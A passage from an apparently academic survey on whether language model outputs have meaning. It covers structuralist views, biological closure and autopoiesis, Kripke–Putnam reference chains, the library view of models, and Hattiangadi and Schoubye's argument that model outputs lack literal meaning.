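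Denson applies this to a model's mistakes. When a chatbot cites a book that does not exist, we can call the citation false only if we take the rest of the output to be about the same authors and libraries that we talk about. If the model's sentences concerned only a world inside it, there would be nothing for us to correct. Denson thinks the sentences connect to our world through the people who wrote the training text. Their individual beliefs are lost when the text is converted into vectors, but taken together those beliefs shape the output. He does not claim that the model believes what it writes.

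Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, replies that such mistakes count as mistakes only for us. A model continues text according to learned patterns in the same way whether the result is true or false. She writes that people and models share tokens but need not share their meanings. She compares models to visitors from another planet, who would bring their own world and have to construct a common one with us. She also thinks Davidson misread his opponents, and that two ways of representing things can be compared even when they lack a common measure.

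The reply preserves the model's world but makes it hard to see what a false output would be. Fazi says that from the model's perspective its outputs are true insofar as they cohere with its encodings, but the outputs come from those encodings. Without some standard that the model could fail to meet, its "world" may be an orderly structure that is not about anything.

Denson's argument is also limited. It shows how readers have to treat a text to interpret it at all, and perhaps that its sentences, as English sentences, are about our world. Someone who believes that a model's words have only derived meaning can accept both points.

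### Relations that people bring to the text

Computer scientists have made a less philosophical version of the structuralist argument. Christopher Manning of Stanford gives the example of someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai but learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. The word then has some meaning for that person, because it is connected to India, reeds and music. Manning argues that if understanding a word's meaning consists of grasping such connections, then language models learn meanings.

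Christoph Durt replies to him in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* that the person in the example already understands "oboe" and "India". Someone who had only the connections between words, and understood none of the words, would be in the same position as the man in Searle's room. Durt means to explain the difference by distinguishing co-text, the surrounding text, from the broader context. A child may learn "cat" from a single example because the furry animal is already part of the child's life, while a model has to work from an enormous amount of co-text.

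Durt doesn't conclude that models merely repeat what they have read. People connected the patterns in the co-text to its context when they used the language, which is why computing with co-text can make up for so much missing context. He reads Derrida's remark that there is nothing outside the text similarly. Derrida later explained that he meant there is nothing outside context, which is very different from claiming that language consists only of words.

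Like Searle in his answer to the robot reply, Durt claims that cameras and motors would only give a model more co-text. But the same argument would apply to people, since a brain also receives only nerve signals, which do not identify their causes. If people nevertheless live in a world and not among signals, the difference must lie in how the signals connect with action, need or history, and Durt would have to show that no machine could have such connections.

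Wolfendale, who is sympathetic to structuralism, finds a different gap in Weatherby's version of it. Frege distinguished an expression's reference, the thing it refers to, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense, which is why it was news that they are the same. Wolfendale says that Weatherby misreads Frege's term for reference as his term for meaning, and so overlooks that a theory can stop treating reference as primary and still start from whole sentences and what follows from them, as theories of inferential role do.

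Wolfendale argues that a system of signs contains both implications and connotations. "That's strange" and "that's queer" have the same implications in most contexts, but the second has associations that can change the direction of a conversation. A model learns both kinds of relation together. The cosines above also fail to separate them, since "cherry" occurs near "pie" far more often than near any other word in the table, even though being a cherry implies nothing about pies. Wolfendale thinks learning the two together explains why models have been better at style than at logical consistency, and he speculates that training on checkable answers helps to separate implications from connotations. The Riemann proof fits his suggestion well, because a proof checker doesn't accept any step based on association alone.

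### Whether the training text is closed

All these accounts treat a model's training text as a system in its own right. But people wrote that text, often because of something other than text. "Cherry" appears near "pie" 442 times, presumably because people bake cherry pies. If cherries were poisonous, the count would be different, and so would the vector.

Two readers made a similar point in comments under Barenholtz's essay. Phillip Hart objected that the structures of language did not create themselves, since people make them anew whenever they learn to talk about the things around them. John Bishop drew on the linguist Roy Harris, who held that people create meaning afresh each time they communicate. On that view, a model reveals the structure of an archive, not of language itself. Weatherby has a partial answer. He describes a model as a slice through a recent state of written language,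 and points out that Saussure also thought the present state of the system reveals more about meaning than its history does. Focusing on the present state may be a good way to study a language, but it does not show that the system would have the same meanings if its history had been different.

The origin of the text also counts against Alvarado's argument that, because the design of language models excludes reference, even their true sentences are true by accident. "Madrid" follows "the capital of Spain is" so often in the corpus because Madrid is the capital and the people who wrote the sentences knew it. The claim is still not true by accident when a model repeats it, just as the times in an accurate copy of a timetable are not correct by accident.

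A finished product is even harder to call closed. Vromen calls the training process a closed textual system, but he applies this only to pretraining and leaves aside the human ratings used afterward.

If Spain moved its capital to Seville tomorrow, a model with fixed weights and no search tool would still write "Madrid is the capital of Spain". The model's relations among words would be the same, but the sentence would now be false. A structuralist can correctly answer that the sentence's truth has changed but its meaning has not. But the move could make the sentence false only because the sentence is about Spain, and being about Spain is not a relation between words.

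## Self-maintenance as a condition of meaning

Structuralists look for meaning in a closed system of relations among signs. Another tradition, which began in biology, looks for closure in the physical parts of an organism. Its followers hold that a system can mean something only if it produces and maintains itself, because only then can things go well or badly for it. On this view, a language model is no better or worse off for writing a true sentence about Madrid than a false one.

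### From living cells to meaning

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word *autopoiesis*, or self-production, for what they thought distinguishes living things. A cell continually makes the components that carry out its processes, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Maturana had argued in 1970 that living is a process of cognition, even in organisms without a nervous system. As *Genealogies of organizational closure* recounts, his experiments on vision had led him to think that perception arises in loops of sensing and acting, not from processing information about a ready-made world. This work helped inspire *enactivism*, the view that organisms make sense of their surroundings by acting to keep themselves going.

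The American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen reached a similar idea by starting from a regress. Suppose a catalyst F turns a material A into a product B. Something else, F₁, has to make F, another thing has to make F₁, and so on without end. In 1958 Rosen proposed a model of the organism in which this series loops back, so that the system's own activity produces whatever makes the catalysts. He called A the material cause of B and F its efficient cause. He later claimed that all organisms, and no other material systems, are "closed to efficient causation", meaning that they produce all the efficient causes within them.

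Howard Pattee's version, which he called *semantic closure* in 1982, is the closest to language. DNA resembles a text because its sequences stand for particular amino acids. But they do so only because certain molecules in the cell read them, and the cell builds those molecules by reading DNA. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, compares this to a computer whose tape produces the device that reads the tape. A language model is faintly similar, since its training text shapes the weights that later process text. However, a training program adjusts those weights, and the text does not build the program or the chips.

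### The definition of closure

The most exact account is the one that Montévil and Mossio give in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*. It starts with a process in which A becomes B, and a time scale τ on which the process takes place. C is a *constraint* on the process at that time scale if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. As far as B is concerned, the process under C's influence is not equivalent to the process without it.
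2. The aspects of C that make this difference stay the same through the process, at the same time scale τ.

An enzyme meets both conditions. It speeds up a reaction that might otherwise take centuries, and it is unchanged when the reaction is over. It does change on a shorter time scale, when it binds to the molecules it acts on, and on a longer one, as it decays. Something is therefore a constraint only in relation to a process and a time scale.

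Because constraints decay, something has to repair or replace them. A constraint C₁ *depends* on a constraint C₂ if C₂ constrains a process that produces the aspects of C₁ that matter for its role, with each constraint acting at its own time scale. For example, ribosomes assemble enzymes by following an RNA copy of a gene, without using up the ribosomes or the RNA. The enzyme therefore depends on both. The dependence is *direct* if, for at least one such aspect, no later process at C₂'s time scale also helps maintain it. An enzyme's shape depends only indirectly on the RNA, because the protein matures after assembly, but the number of enzymes depends on the RNA directly.

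A set of constraints is *closed* if each member depends directly on at least one other member, and at least one other member depends on it. The closure is *strict* if the set also cannot be split into two closed sets.

In Jaeger's description of a cell, for example, the constraints include the enzymes, the membrane (with its pumps and channels) and the fluid inside.

- A protein folds into its working shape only in suitable fluid, and the fluid's chemical balance stays steady while the protein folds. The enzymes therefore depend directly on the fluid.
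- The membrane regulates which nutrients and salts enter and leave, and it survives their passage. The fluid depends directly on the membrane for its chemical balance.
- Enzymes control the reactions that make the membrane's fats. The membrane depends directly on the enzymes for its supply of these.

Each constraint depends on another and helps to maintain another, and no smaller group of them is closed. The set is therefore strictly closed, even though the cell takes in food and energy from outside. The water cycle is not closed in this sense, because its constraints, such as the sun and the ground, lie outside it. Clouds become rain and rain becomes rivers, but they do not constrain one another.

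### Applying the definition to a language model

For a language model, the process leads from the text so far to the next token. The weights affect the result, so they meet the first condition. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "Elephants don't play". An untrained network might give the highest probability to "purple", while a trained one gives it to "chess". The weights also meet the second condition, because producing a token doesn't change them. They are therefore a constraint on generation in the same sense that an enzyme is a constraint on a reaction.

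The weights also depend on other constraints. The training program and its objective stay the same while they shape the weights. After training, the computer's memory has to preserve the weights, and people have to keep the computer running.

In ordinary use, however, the model's output maintains none of these things. It does create one new constraint, the text itself. If a model begins by writing a plan, the plan influences the tokens that follow and stays unchanged while the model generates them. The plan depends on the weights, but not the reverse, so the two do not form a closed set.

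Rubin and colleagues call memory, tool use and training on people's feedback "engineered approximations of closure", and "approximations" seems the right word, because each falls short of the definition. Stored notes and search results constrain later output but do not change the model's weights. Feedback training comes closer, because the model's own answers, once people rate them, lead to changes in the weights. But the weights do not produce or maintain the raters, the training program or the hardware.

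### From closure to norms to meaning

Montévil and Mossio do not discuss the meaning of sentences. They claim that closed constraints have biological functions, as the heart does in driving the flow of blood. To reach a conclusion about language models, critics need a longer argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. If a system's constraints are closed, its continued existence depends on its own activity.
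2. If a system's existence depends on its own activity, some things are good or bad for it, so it has norms of its own.
3. Only a system with norms of its own can mean something by a sign.
4. A language model's constraints are not closed, and it has no other source of norms.
5. Therefore a language model does not mean anything by what it writes.

Premise 1 is plausible, given that constraints decay. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) defend something close to premise 2. They argue that biological organization has a purpose of its own because the effects of its activity help determine the conditions of its existence. Sugar keeps a bacterium's metabolism going and poison damages it, and this would be true even if no biologist had ever studied bacteria.

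But showing what keeps something going does not by itself show what is good for it. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, and few people would say that a draft is bad for the flame. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) consider persistence too weak a test for agency, since flames, hurricanes and thermostats can all pass it. Closure excludes the flame, which does not rebuild its wick. A skeptic can still ask why rebuilding one's own parts should make persistence good. Nave (2022) defends the step from closure to purpose in the thesis *Every body's gotta eat*, but accepts that the argument will probably not convince someone who thinks subjectivity is nothing but atoms.

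Premise 3 is harder to defend. Meaning does seem to involve a norm, because the sentence "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" is incorrect. But a teacher can write that sentence and stay healthy, and a false belief can even help someone survive. The sentence is incorrect by a norm of truth, while closure provides at best a norm of survival. Someone who accepts premise 3 has to explain how the norm of truth develops from the norm of survival. Closure also can't be enough for understanding language, since bacteria have it.

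Barandiaran and Almendros offer a partial explanation. They hold that norms arise from habits as well as from metabolism. A person's habits support one another and make up an identity, which the person maintains by acting on it. For example, someone who identifies as a philosopher tries hard to write accurately, a goal that has little to do with staying alive. This account brings norms closer to language, but it also changes the requirement. A network of habits must now maintain itself, and it is less clear that only a living thing could have such a network. A model with fixed weights doesn't have one, because using the model doesn't change its weights, but a model that kept learning from its own activity might.

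Premise 4 also assumes that norms have no other source. Some philosophers think that a history of selection can give rise to norms, and training may be such a history.

### Whether a language model is an agent

Enactive critics usually apply these ideas to agency first. Agency matters for speaker meaning because speaker meaning depends on intentions, which only agents have. Barandiaran and Almendros use three conditions for agency that Barandiaran and other colleagues proposed in 2009.

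| Condition | A bacterium | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: the system produces or sustains itself as something distinct from its environment | Makes its own metabolic network and membrane | Not met: people build and maintain it |
| Normativity: its norms come from what it needs to continue | Sugar is good for it and poison is bad | Not met: engineers supply the objective, and failure does not endanger the system |
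| Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of its interaction with the environment | Swims toward sugar | Partly met: it reacts to prompts, but its own output can steer what it does next |

They add that it is hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the text being processed, the weights or the hardware, but the hardware works the same way whatever it computes.

As evidence that models lack norms, Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a model can often find the errors in its answer when asked but does not notice them otherwise. This is less convincing now that models reason step by step and often correct themselves without being asked. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that training a model to do this gives its output the structure of purposeful behavior without giving the model a purpose. Their better evidence is that nothing is at stake for the model, which remains true when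 it corrects itself.

They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks" whose output still has derived meaning. ChatGPT gets this meaning from its training text and extends it through its own written reasoning. They also acknowledge that under a rival theory, which defines mind as drawing inferences from representations, it is difficult to deny that language models are agents. Their verdict therefore depends on accepting the enactive account of agency.

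Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann extended this criticism to language in *Large Models of What?* (2024). They argue that language is something people do together, and that no corpus could contain all of it. They say models lack three features of this activity: embodiment, participation and precariousness (having something to lose). They discuss "algospeak", the changing code words that people use to get posts past automatic moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill". The example shows that people invent words when something is at stake for them, but not that every meaningful use of a word needs a stake. A remark about Spain's capital is meaningful even though very little usually depends on it.

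Jaeger proposes replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry". He gives three reasons for thinking that algorithms are not agents. First, nobody gave organisms the goal of staying alive, whereas an algorithm's goals always come from somebody else. Second, engineers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs, while in a cell the equivalents of the two continually produce each other. Third, organisms live in a "large world" of ambiguous and badly defined problems, whereas algorithms operate in a "small world" of well-defined data.

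Jaeger inferred from the third difference that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguity or use common sense, and he predicted that they would never surpass people in general intelligence. The claim about common sense has not held up well. Barandiaran and Almendros list several tests of common sense, some designed to be especially hard for language models, that models have since passed. These results do not refute what Jaeger says about goals, but they suggest that a system can acquire many of the abilities he had in mind without manufacturing itself, so self-manufacture must matter for some reason other than performance.

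### Replies to the argument

One reply is that the condition concerns life or agency and has little to do with meaning. Its defenders do use it for different purposes. For Barandiaran and Almendros it is a condition of agency, and for Nave it is also a basis for intentionality. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) uses metabolism to explain consciousness. None of this affects sentence meaning. The inscription on a gravestone means something although the gravestone does not maintain itself. Someone could therefore accept the argument and still agree that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary English meaning when Claude writes it. The argument bears on whether Claude means anything by the sentence and whether Claude's internal states have original meaning.

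Defenders of language models can also argue that a system's purposes may come from outside it. Jaeger treats the external origin of an algorithm's goals as decisive, but people get many of their goals from parents and employers, and a guide dog gets its goals from a trainer. Even the drive to survive comes from evolution, which began long before any present organism existed. An enactivist can answer that the dog already needed food and company, and that the trainer attached new goals to those needs. A language model has no such needs, and its reward in training is only a number that determines how its weights change.

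That is a real difference between the dog and the model, but it matters only if every purpose must rest on self-preservation. People sometimes knowingly give their lives for a cause, and the cause is still their own purpose. Human purposes can therefore outgrow the need to survive, even if they begin with it. The example of the dog does not show whether something that never had this need could have purposes.

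A third reply is that closure comes in degrees, so that models might have some of it. Montévil and Mossio treat closure as a yes-or-no matter, though they add that biologists never have a complete list of an organism's constraints. López-Díaz and Gershenson do not want agency to be all or nothing, and they distinguish four conditions:

- *Autonomy* is the regeneration of a system's own constraints.
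- *Goal-directedness* is activity that tends to keep the system viable.
- *Agency* in their narrower sense is the ability to anticipate what may happen and adjust to it.
- *Open-endedness* is the ability to reshape the system's own future possibilities.

They order these conditions only partially and allow for side cases. A similar scheme could describe a language model as having some anticipation and no regeneration, which would be more informative than saying it fails the test. But it would not show that the model has a small amount of closure, because a series of dependences that never returns to its starting point is not closed at all.

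### Whether a computer could simulate closure

Rosen also made the stronger claim that no computer program can fully capture an organism. Others dispute this, and in 2009 Mossio and two colleagues published a computable model of Rosen's kind of closure. Rubin and colleagues object that the model relies on computations that never finish. If every computation has to finish, they argue, the model runs into the halting problem, Turing's result that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

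This objection is weak. The halting problem rules out a single method for determining whether any given program will finish, but it does not prevent a computer from simulating a particular cell minute by minute. Programs also do not have to finish, and an operating system is designed to run indefinitely. Rubin and colleagues also argue that protein folding is not algorithmic. They note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, still does not match laboratory results perfectly, but this is not evidence that a perfect program is impossible.

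They call their conclusions provisional and separate three claims that people often confuse. The first is that no algorithm can generate an organism's behavior. The second is that no finite formal system can completely describe an organism. The third is that theories of mind as information processing fail to explain cognition, even if they predict it. Only the first would make it impossible in principle to simulate an organism.

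The case against present language models doesn't require any of these claims, because a model's weights don't depend on its output, whether or not a computer could simulate a cell. Jaeger concedes that algorithms can reproduce the dynamics of closure and points to computational models in which operations change the program's own rules. But such a simulation would maintain only a simulated membrane, and people would still have to maintain the computer.

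### Models that train their successors or pay their own way

Some models already help to produce others. Barandiaran and Almendros describe how the company DeepSeek used a large model to generate about 800,000 chains of reasoning for training smaller ones. If a model also wrote the code that trained its successor, the successor's weights would depend on the code, and the code on the first model's weights. But the first model's weights would not depend on the successor, so the models would form a line of descent, not a closed set. Organisms form lines of descent too, but each organism also maintains itself.

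A model that kept retraining itself would be harder to exclude. If its training code needed regular replacement, the model could write the new code, which would then renew the model's weights. The code would constrain each training run, and the weights would constrain the writing of the code, with each staying fixed during the process it constrains. Each would depend directly on the other, so the pair seems to satisfy Montévil and Mossio's definition. People would still supply the hardware, but the definition allows for constraints outside the closed set, and every organism relies on some.

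An even simpler case would be two notes in an agent's memory, each with an instruction to rewrite the other before the harness deletes it. These notes also seem to form a closed set, but it is hard to believe that anything could be good or bad for them. If closure is this easy to achieve, premise 2 needs a further condition.

Nave suggests that the parts must also be precarious. Her example is the control center of Britain's electricity grid, which keeps the power lines at a constant 400 kilovolts and itself runs on electricity from the grid. If it failed at this task, it would stop working once its backup generators ran out, so in that sense its activity depends on its own success. But its transistors and copper wires would not fall apart in a blackout, and it could continue exactly as before when the power came back. A cell without energy loses the enzymes and membrane it would need to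 start again.

By this test, a model that earned money and rented its own servers would resemble the control center. If it ran out of money, its weights could stay on a disk for years and then run again unchanged. If the people who maintained the servers also lived on the model's earnings, they and the model would depend on each other. But under Montévil and Mossio's rule, closure belongs to the most inclusive set of mutually dependent constraints, which here would be the whole business, not the model.

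Precariousness is not a clear boundary either. Clinics keep human embryos frozen for years with their metabolism at a standstill, and many develop normally after thawing. Conversely, if a model had to pay for its own storage and the server company deleted its files as soon as payments stopped, its weights would exist only while it earned enough. Nave could answer that this danger comes from the company's policy, whereas a cell decays because of what it is made of. That is true, but the difference does not obviously determine whether the model means anything by "Madrid". An organism's needs may help explain how its internal states can be about food or danger, but people's ability to talk about a distant city that has never affected their survival seems to need another explanation.

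## Reference through causal history and speakers' intentions

Most people who talk about Madrid have never lived there, and some could not find it on a map. In the early 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed an account of how these people's words can still refer to the city. The account is called *externalism* because it makes a word's reference depend partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, such as where the speaker got the word. If externalism is right, a language model that learned about Madrid only from text may be able to refer to the city in much the same way.

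### How names refer

Kripke argued against the description theory, which he attributed to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. On this theory, competent speakers associate each name with a description, and the name refers to the one thing that fits that description. For example, a speaker might associate "Peano" with "the Italian mathematician who wrote down axioms for arithmetic".

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt one of Kripke's counterexamples. Luke, who is taking a logic class, has read only one sentence about Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke then texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." If the name referred to whoever fits the description Luke associates with it, it would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. But the message is false, because the name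 refers to Peano even though Luke knows almost nothing about him except that people call him Peano.

Kripke's alternative has two parts, which Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, sets out as follows:

- *Fixing the reference.* Someone introduces the name, either in the presence of its bearer or by stipulating that it is to stand for whatever fits a certain description.
- *Passing it on.* Another speaker hears the name from someone who already uses it, and intends to use it as that person did.

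A speaker far along such a chain may know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist, and be unable to tell him from Murray Gell-Mann, another famous physicist. Kripke held that this speaker still refers to Feynman, because the chain leads back to Feynman.

Putnam made similar arguments about words for kinds of things. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But they referred to different liquids, because each community had always used the word for the liquid around it. Putnam also pointed out that speakers rely on experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but someone who points at an elm and says "That's a beech" is wrong, because "beech" refers to the trees that experts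 call beeches.

### One name on its way into a model

Suppose a user asks a language model who proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and the model makes Luke's mistake. The name in its answer has roughly this history:

1. In 1858 a couple named Peano, who lived near Cuneo in northern Italy, had a son and named him Giuseppe. Relatives, neighbors and teachers learned the name.
2. Mathematicians who knew Peano used his surname in letters and articles, and readers who had never met him took it from them.
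3. Later writers used the name in textbooks, encyclopedias and web pages, intending to write about the same man.
4. A company copied many of these pages into a training corpus. Pretraining then made the name likely in the places where writers had used it.
5. The model gives the name a high probability after the user's question, and "Peano" appears on the screen.

The output depends causally on the man at the start of the chain. If his surname had been Rossi, the model would have written "Rossi". In the first three steps, people passed the name to one another and meant to keep talking about the same man. In the fourth step, a program processed the name along with billions of other words, and philosophers disagree about whether this step breaks the chain.

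Mandelkern and Linzen think the chain may well continue. They compare Luke's message with a trail that ants happen to leave in the sand in the shape of the same sentence. Luke knows almost nothing about Peano, but his message is about Peano because he got the name from a community that uses it for Peano. The ants' trail has no such history, so it is not about Peano. The model got the name from the same community as Luke. Critics often argue that a model receives only forms and that form does not determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that these forms have a history of use, which can fix what they refer to even if the model has no access to that history.

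This is compatible with part of what Bender and Koller say. Their octopus might never learn what a coconut is and still send messages in which "coconut" refers to coconuts.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether the model's "Peano" refers depends on whether the model belongs to the speech community in the right way. They take its ordinary-looking conversation as initial evidence that it does, but do not claim to have a decisive argument. They end with an imagined man, Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to write competently about Peano, most of us would accept that he was referring to Peano. The example shows that isolation from the world need not prevent reference. But Izzy is human and presumably intends something by what he writes, so the example does not show that a system without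 intentions could refer.

### Whether the chain needs an intention

Kripke thought that someone who learns a name must intend to use it as the person who passed it on did, in order to keep its reference. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark got the name from other people, but is not using it to refer to the emperor. If language models have no intentions, they seem to fail Kripke's condition.

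How demanding the condition is depends on which intention it requires. Luke intends to speak truly about whoever proved incompleteness. That person is Gödel, so this intention cannot be what makes Luke's word refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen find a weaker requirement more plausible, that the speaker must implicitly intend to use a word in line with its history in the community. Small children meet this requirement without being able to explain what reference is. Ants do not meet it, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models do.

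**Koch argues that design can replace intention.** He assumes that models have no mental states and argues that the names they use refer anyway. On his account, people use familiar names automatically, so it is enough that they don't intend to change the reference. But when a speaker first learns a name, something has to ensure continuity with earlier use. Koch argues that a model's design does what an intention does in people, because engineers build models to go on using words as the training texts use them. Kripke introduced the intention to exclude cases like someone hearing the name "Napoleon" and giving it to a pet aardvark, and a model cannot decide on its own to depart from normal use.

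A user can, however, tell a chatbot about an aardvark named Napoleon, and the chatbot will then use the name for the aardvark. Koch accepts that a model could take over a name's reference from a chat message for the length of that chat. The design therefore ensures continuity with both the corpus and the user, and something else has to determine which of them a given use of "Napoleon" continues.

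In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Mitchell Green, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, objects to Koch's claim about design. He doubts that models apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Models learn from statistics over vectors, which is apparently not how people learn. Also, a person who calls a beach ball red may be looking at it, which a text-only model cannot do. Green also thinks Koch overlooked implicit intentions. If a woman mentioned Barack Obama several times and then told us she had not intended to refer to anyone, we would be less sure that she had referred to him.

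Koch's reply, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, answers the comparison to people well. His argument requires only that models continue the practice of using a name, by whatever mechanism, and externalism was meant to cover speakers who could not recognize the name's bearer. The reply is less successful against the point about implicit intentions. Speakers who use Obama's name usually have such an intention, which does not prove that they must, but Koch still needs a reason to think that design is an adequate substitute for the intention and does not merely have similar effects.

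Green prefers a different argument for the same conclusion. J. L. Austin used the term *phatic act* for uttering words as words of a certain language with a certain grammar, whether or not the speaker knows what they mean. Green can say "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "The dog barks", while knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb, and the words keep their Swahili meaning. Green argues that models perform phatic acts too, because they are sensitive to grammar, and that their words therefore keep their ordinary meaning. The argument covers words such as "all", "not" and "must", which are hard to imagine being introduced in a naming ceremony.

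Koch answers that phatic acts also require intentions, since someone whose cough happens to sound like "go" has not said the word. He adds that grammar does not determine who a name stands for. If he made up the name "Buguhajorishka" and someone happened to have it, he would not be referring to that person. Green could reply that the invented name is not a word of Koch's language. But a name presumably belongs to a language because people have used it there, so Green would have to rely on the history of use that his account was meant to avoid.

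In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler (2025) also disagrees with Koch, arguing that a model's names are not connected to human chains of communication at all. He still holds that the model's outputs can have meaning and be true or false.

In *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Jessica Pepp goes further than Koch and argues that reference requires no intention. As Millière and Buckner summarize her "austere" account, reference can pass from one user to the next by mechanical repetition. Pepp supports this with cases in which people refer involuntarily and with the competence of children. One advantage of her account is that it needs no substitute for intention. It also seems to imply that a parrot trained to say "Peano" produces a word that refers to Peano. This is easier to accept if we remember that only the word would refer to him, not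 the parrot.

In Millière and Buckner's summary, Emma Borg argues that a model's outputs inherit their content through deference to the linguistic community. This is the content that English words and sentences have in general, whoever produces them. Borg does not credit models with original meaning or conscious understanding. She had argued earlier that even if a word first acquired its meaning because a speaker intended something by it and others took up the practice, later speakers need not repeat that intention each time they follow the convention.

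Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that philosophers asking whether language models use words meaningfully have often applied the wrong kind of theory. They have used theories of mental content, which explain how a perception or belief can be about something. Grindrod doubts that models trained only to predict text meet the conditions these theories set. He turns instead to theories of linguistic meaning, which allow a speaker to rely on an existing linguistic system.

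One of these comes from Gareth Evans, who noticed that the intention Kripke describes does not always preserve reference. In Evans's best-known example, "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo applied it to the island, intending to follow local use, and it is now the island's name. Evans later proposed that each name has a public practice, a body of information that a community associates with the bearer. *Producers* know the bearer directly and can add to or correct the information. *Consumers* rely on what producers have supplied, as everyone alive today does with Aristotle. Grindrod argues that models are consumers of every name they use. As evidence that they have absorbed the relevant information, he cites tests in which early models had to classify names, for instance by identifying those in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS" as a person, a place and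 an organization.

Grindrod drops Evans's further requirement that speakers intend to take part in a particular practice. He suggests that what follows in the conversation could settle which practice a name belongs to. He reaches the same conclusion about models using Ruth Millikan's theory, which traces a word's meaning to the function that has kept people using it. He admits that words like "that" remain difficult, because the usual alternatives to intentions are pointing, tone of voice and what is in plain view, and a text-only model has little or no access to these.

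### Models as libraries

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend what they call *bibliotechnism*, the view that language models are cultural technologies, like printing presses and photocopiers, that transmit what people have written. The title contrasts a library, which contains meaningful sentences but means nothing by them, with a librarian, who can tell a visitor something that is in none of the books.

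Unlike libraries, models produce sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald reply that new text can still have derived meaning if its content depends in the right way on the content of human text. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because Carson's book is, and because the copier preserves whatever makes the book readable. They argue that training likewise makes a model's output depend causally on whether the text in its corpus is intelligible. If people had filled the corpus with gibberish, the model would produce gibberish.

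They then raise a problem for their own view. Suppose a user asks a model to draw a village out of keyboard characters, and the model adds that the crooked tower on the left is called Oskar. Nothing in the corpus used "Oskar" for this tower, because the tower did not exist until the model drew it. If the name refers to the tower, it cannot have inherited that reference from human text.

Lederman and Mahowald respond that models may have the intentions needed to introduce names. They appeal to interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and intentions best explain its behavior. Pepp suggests something weaker than an intention, a basic capacity to have a particular object in mind, which a model might get from processing its input and its own output.

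The library view might also survive without either addition. Kripke allowed people to introduce a name by description, and every word in "the crooked tower on the left" has an inherited meaning. Koch finds it plausible that a model could introduce names this way. A description on a screen does not name anything by itself. Similarly, a printer that produced random sentences would not name the Eiffel Tower by printing "Let us call the Eiffel Tower Oskar". But if the user replies "Make Oskar taller", the user's intention can establish the name. The hard cases are those in which a model introduces a name and keeps using it consistently before anyone has read it.

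### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that none of this gives a model's output literal meaning. Their argument has two premises:

1. A string of words has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions and beliefs about what the words mean.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. Therefore the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

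They begin the case for premise 1 with ambiguity. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and thinks she means a cricket bat. Most people would judge that what she said is false, so her intention must have determined what "bat" meant, even though the circumstances favored the other reading. Intentions also seem to determine whom a pronoun refers to, and whether "Malik is quite tall" compares Malik with other five-year-olds or with everyone.

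Hattiangadi and Schoubye add a more general argument, since critics could accept all this but say it affects only some outputs. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, and infinitely many possible languages could use the same ones. Conventions give them meanings in English, but conventions differ between communities, as with the Canadian and British senses of "boot". A speaker's intentions determine which conventions apply.

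The example of Sita is good evidence that a speaker's intention can override the context, but it does not show that context fails to settle reference when there is no such intention. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that in "Kim won't eat the kiwi", the surrounding text can show whether a model's "kiwi" is the fruit or the bird. Where nothing settles the matter, the output may be ambiguous, as Green says of "Aristotle" when it could name either the philosopher or the shipping magnate, but that would not make it meaningless. The more general argument avoids this reply but faces Borg's, that conventions may need intentions to arise but not each time they are used.

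For premise 2, Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not demand conscious planning. An implicit intention is enough, and Sita has one if her thought about a bat explains why she says "bat". They give several reasons why models lack even this:

- Tokens often do not match meaningful units, so the model loses information about which strings are words.
- A model represents "bat" by the same vector whether it is an animal or a piece of sporting equipment.
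- The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors identifies them as language.
- Training rewards only correct prediction of tokens, so any implicit beliefs would be about tokens.
- A program picks each token partly at random. Sita also chooses among wordings, but hers all express the same thought, while a model's options may not.

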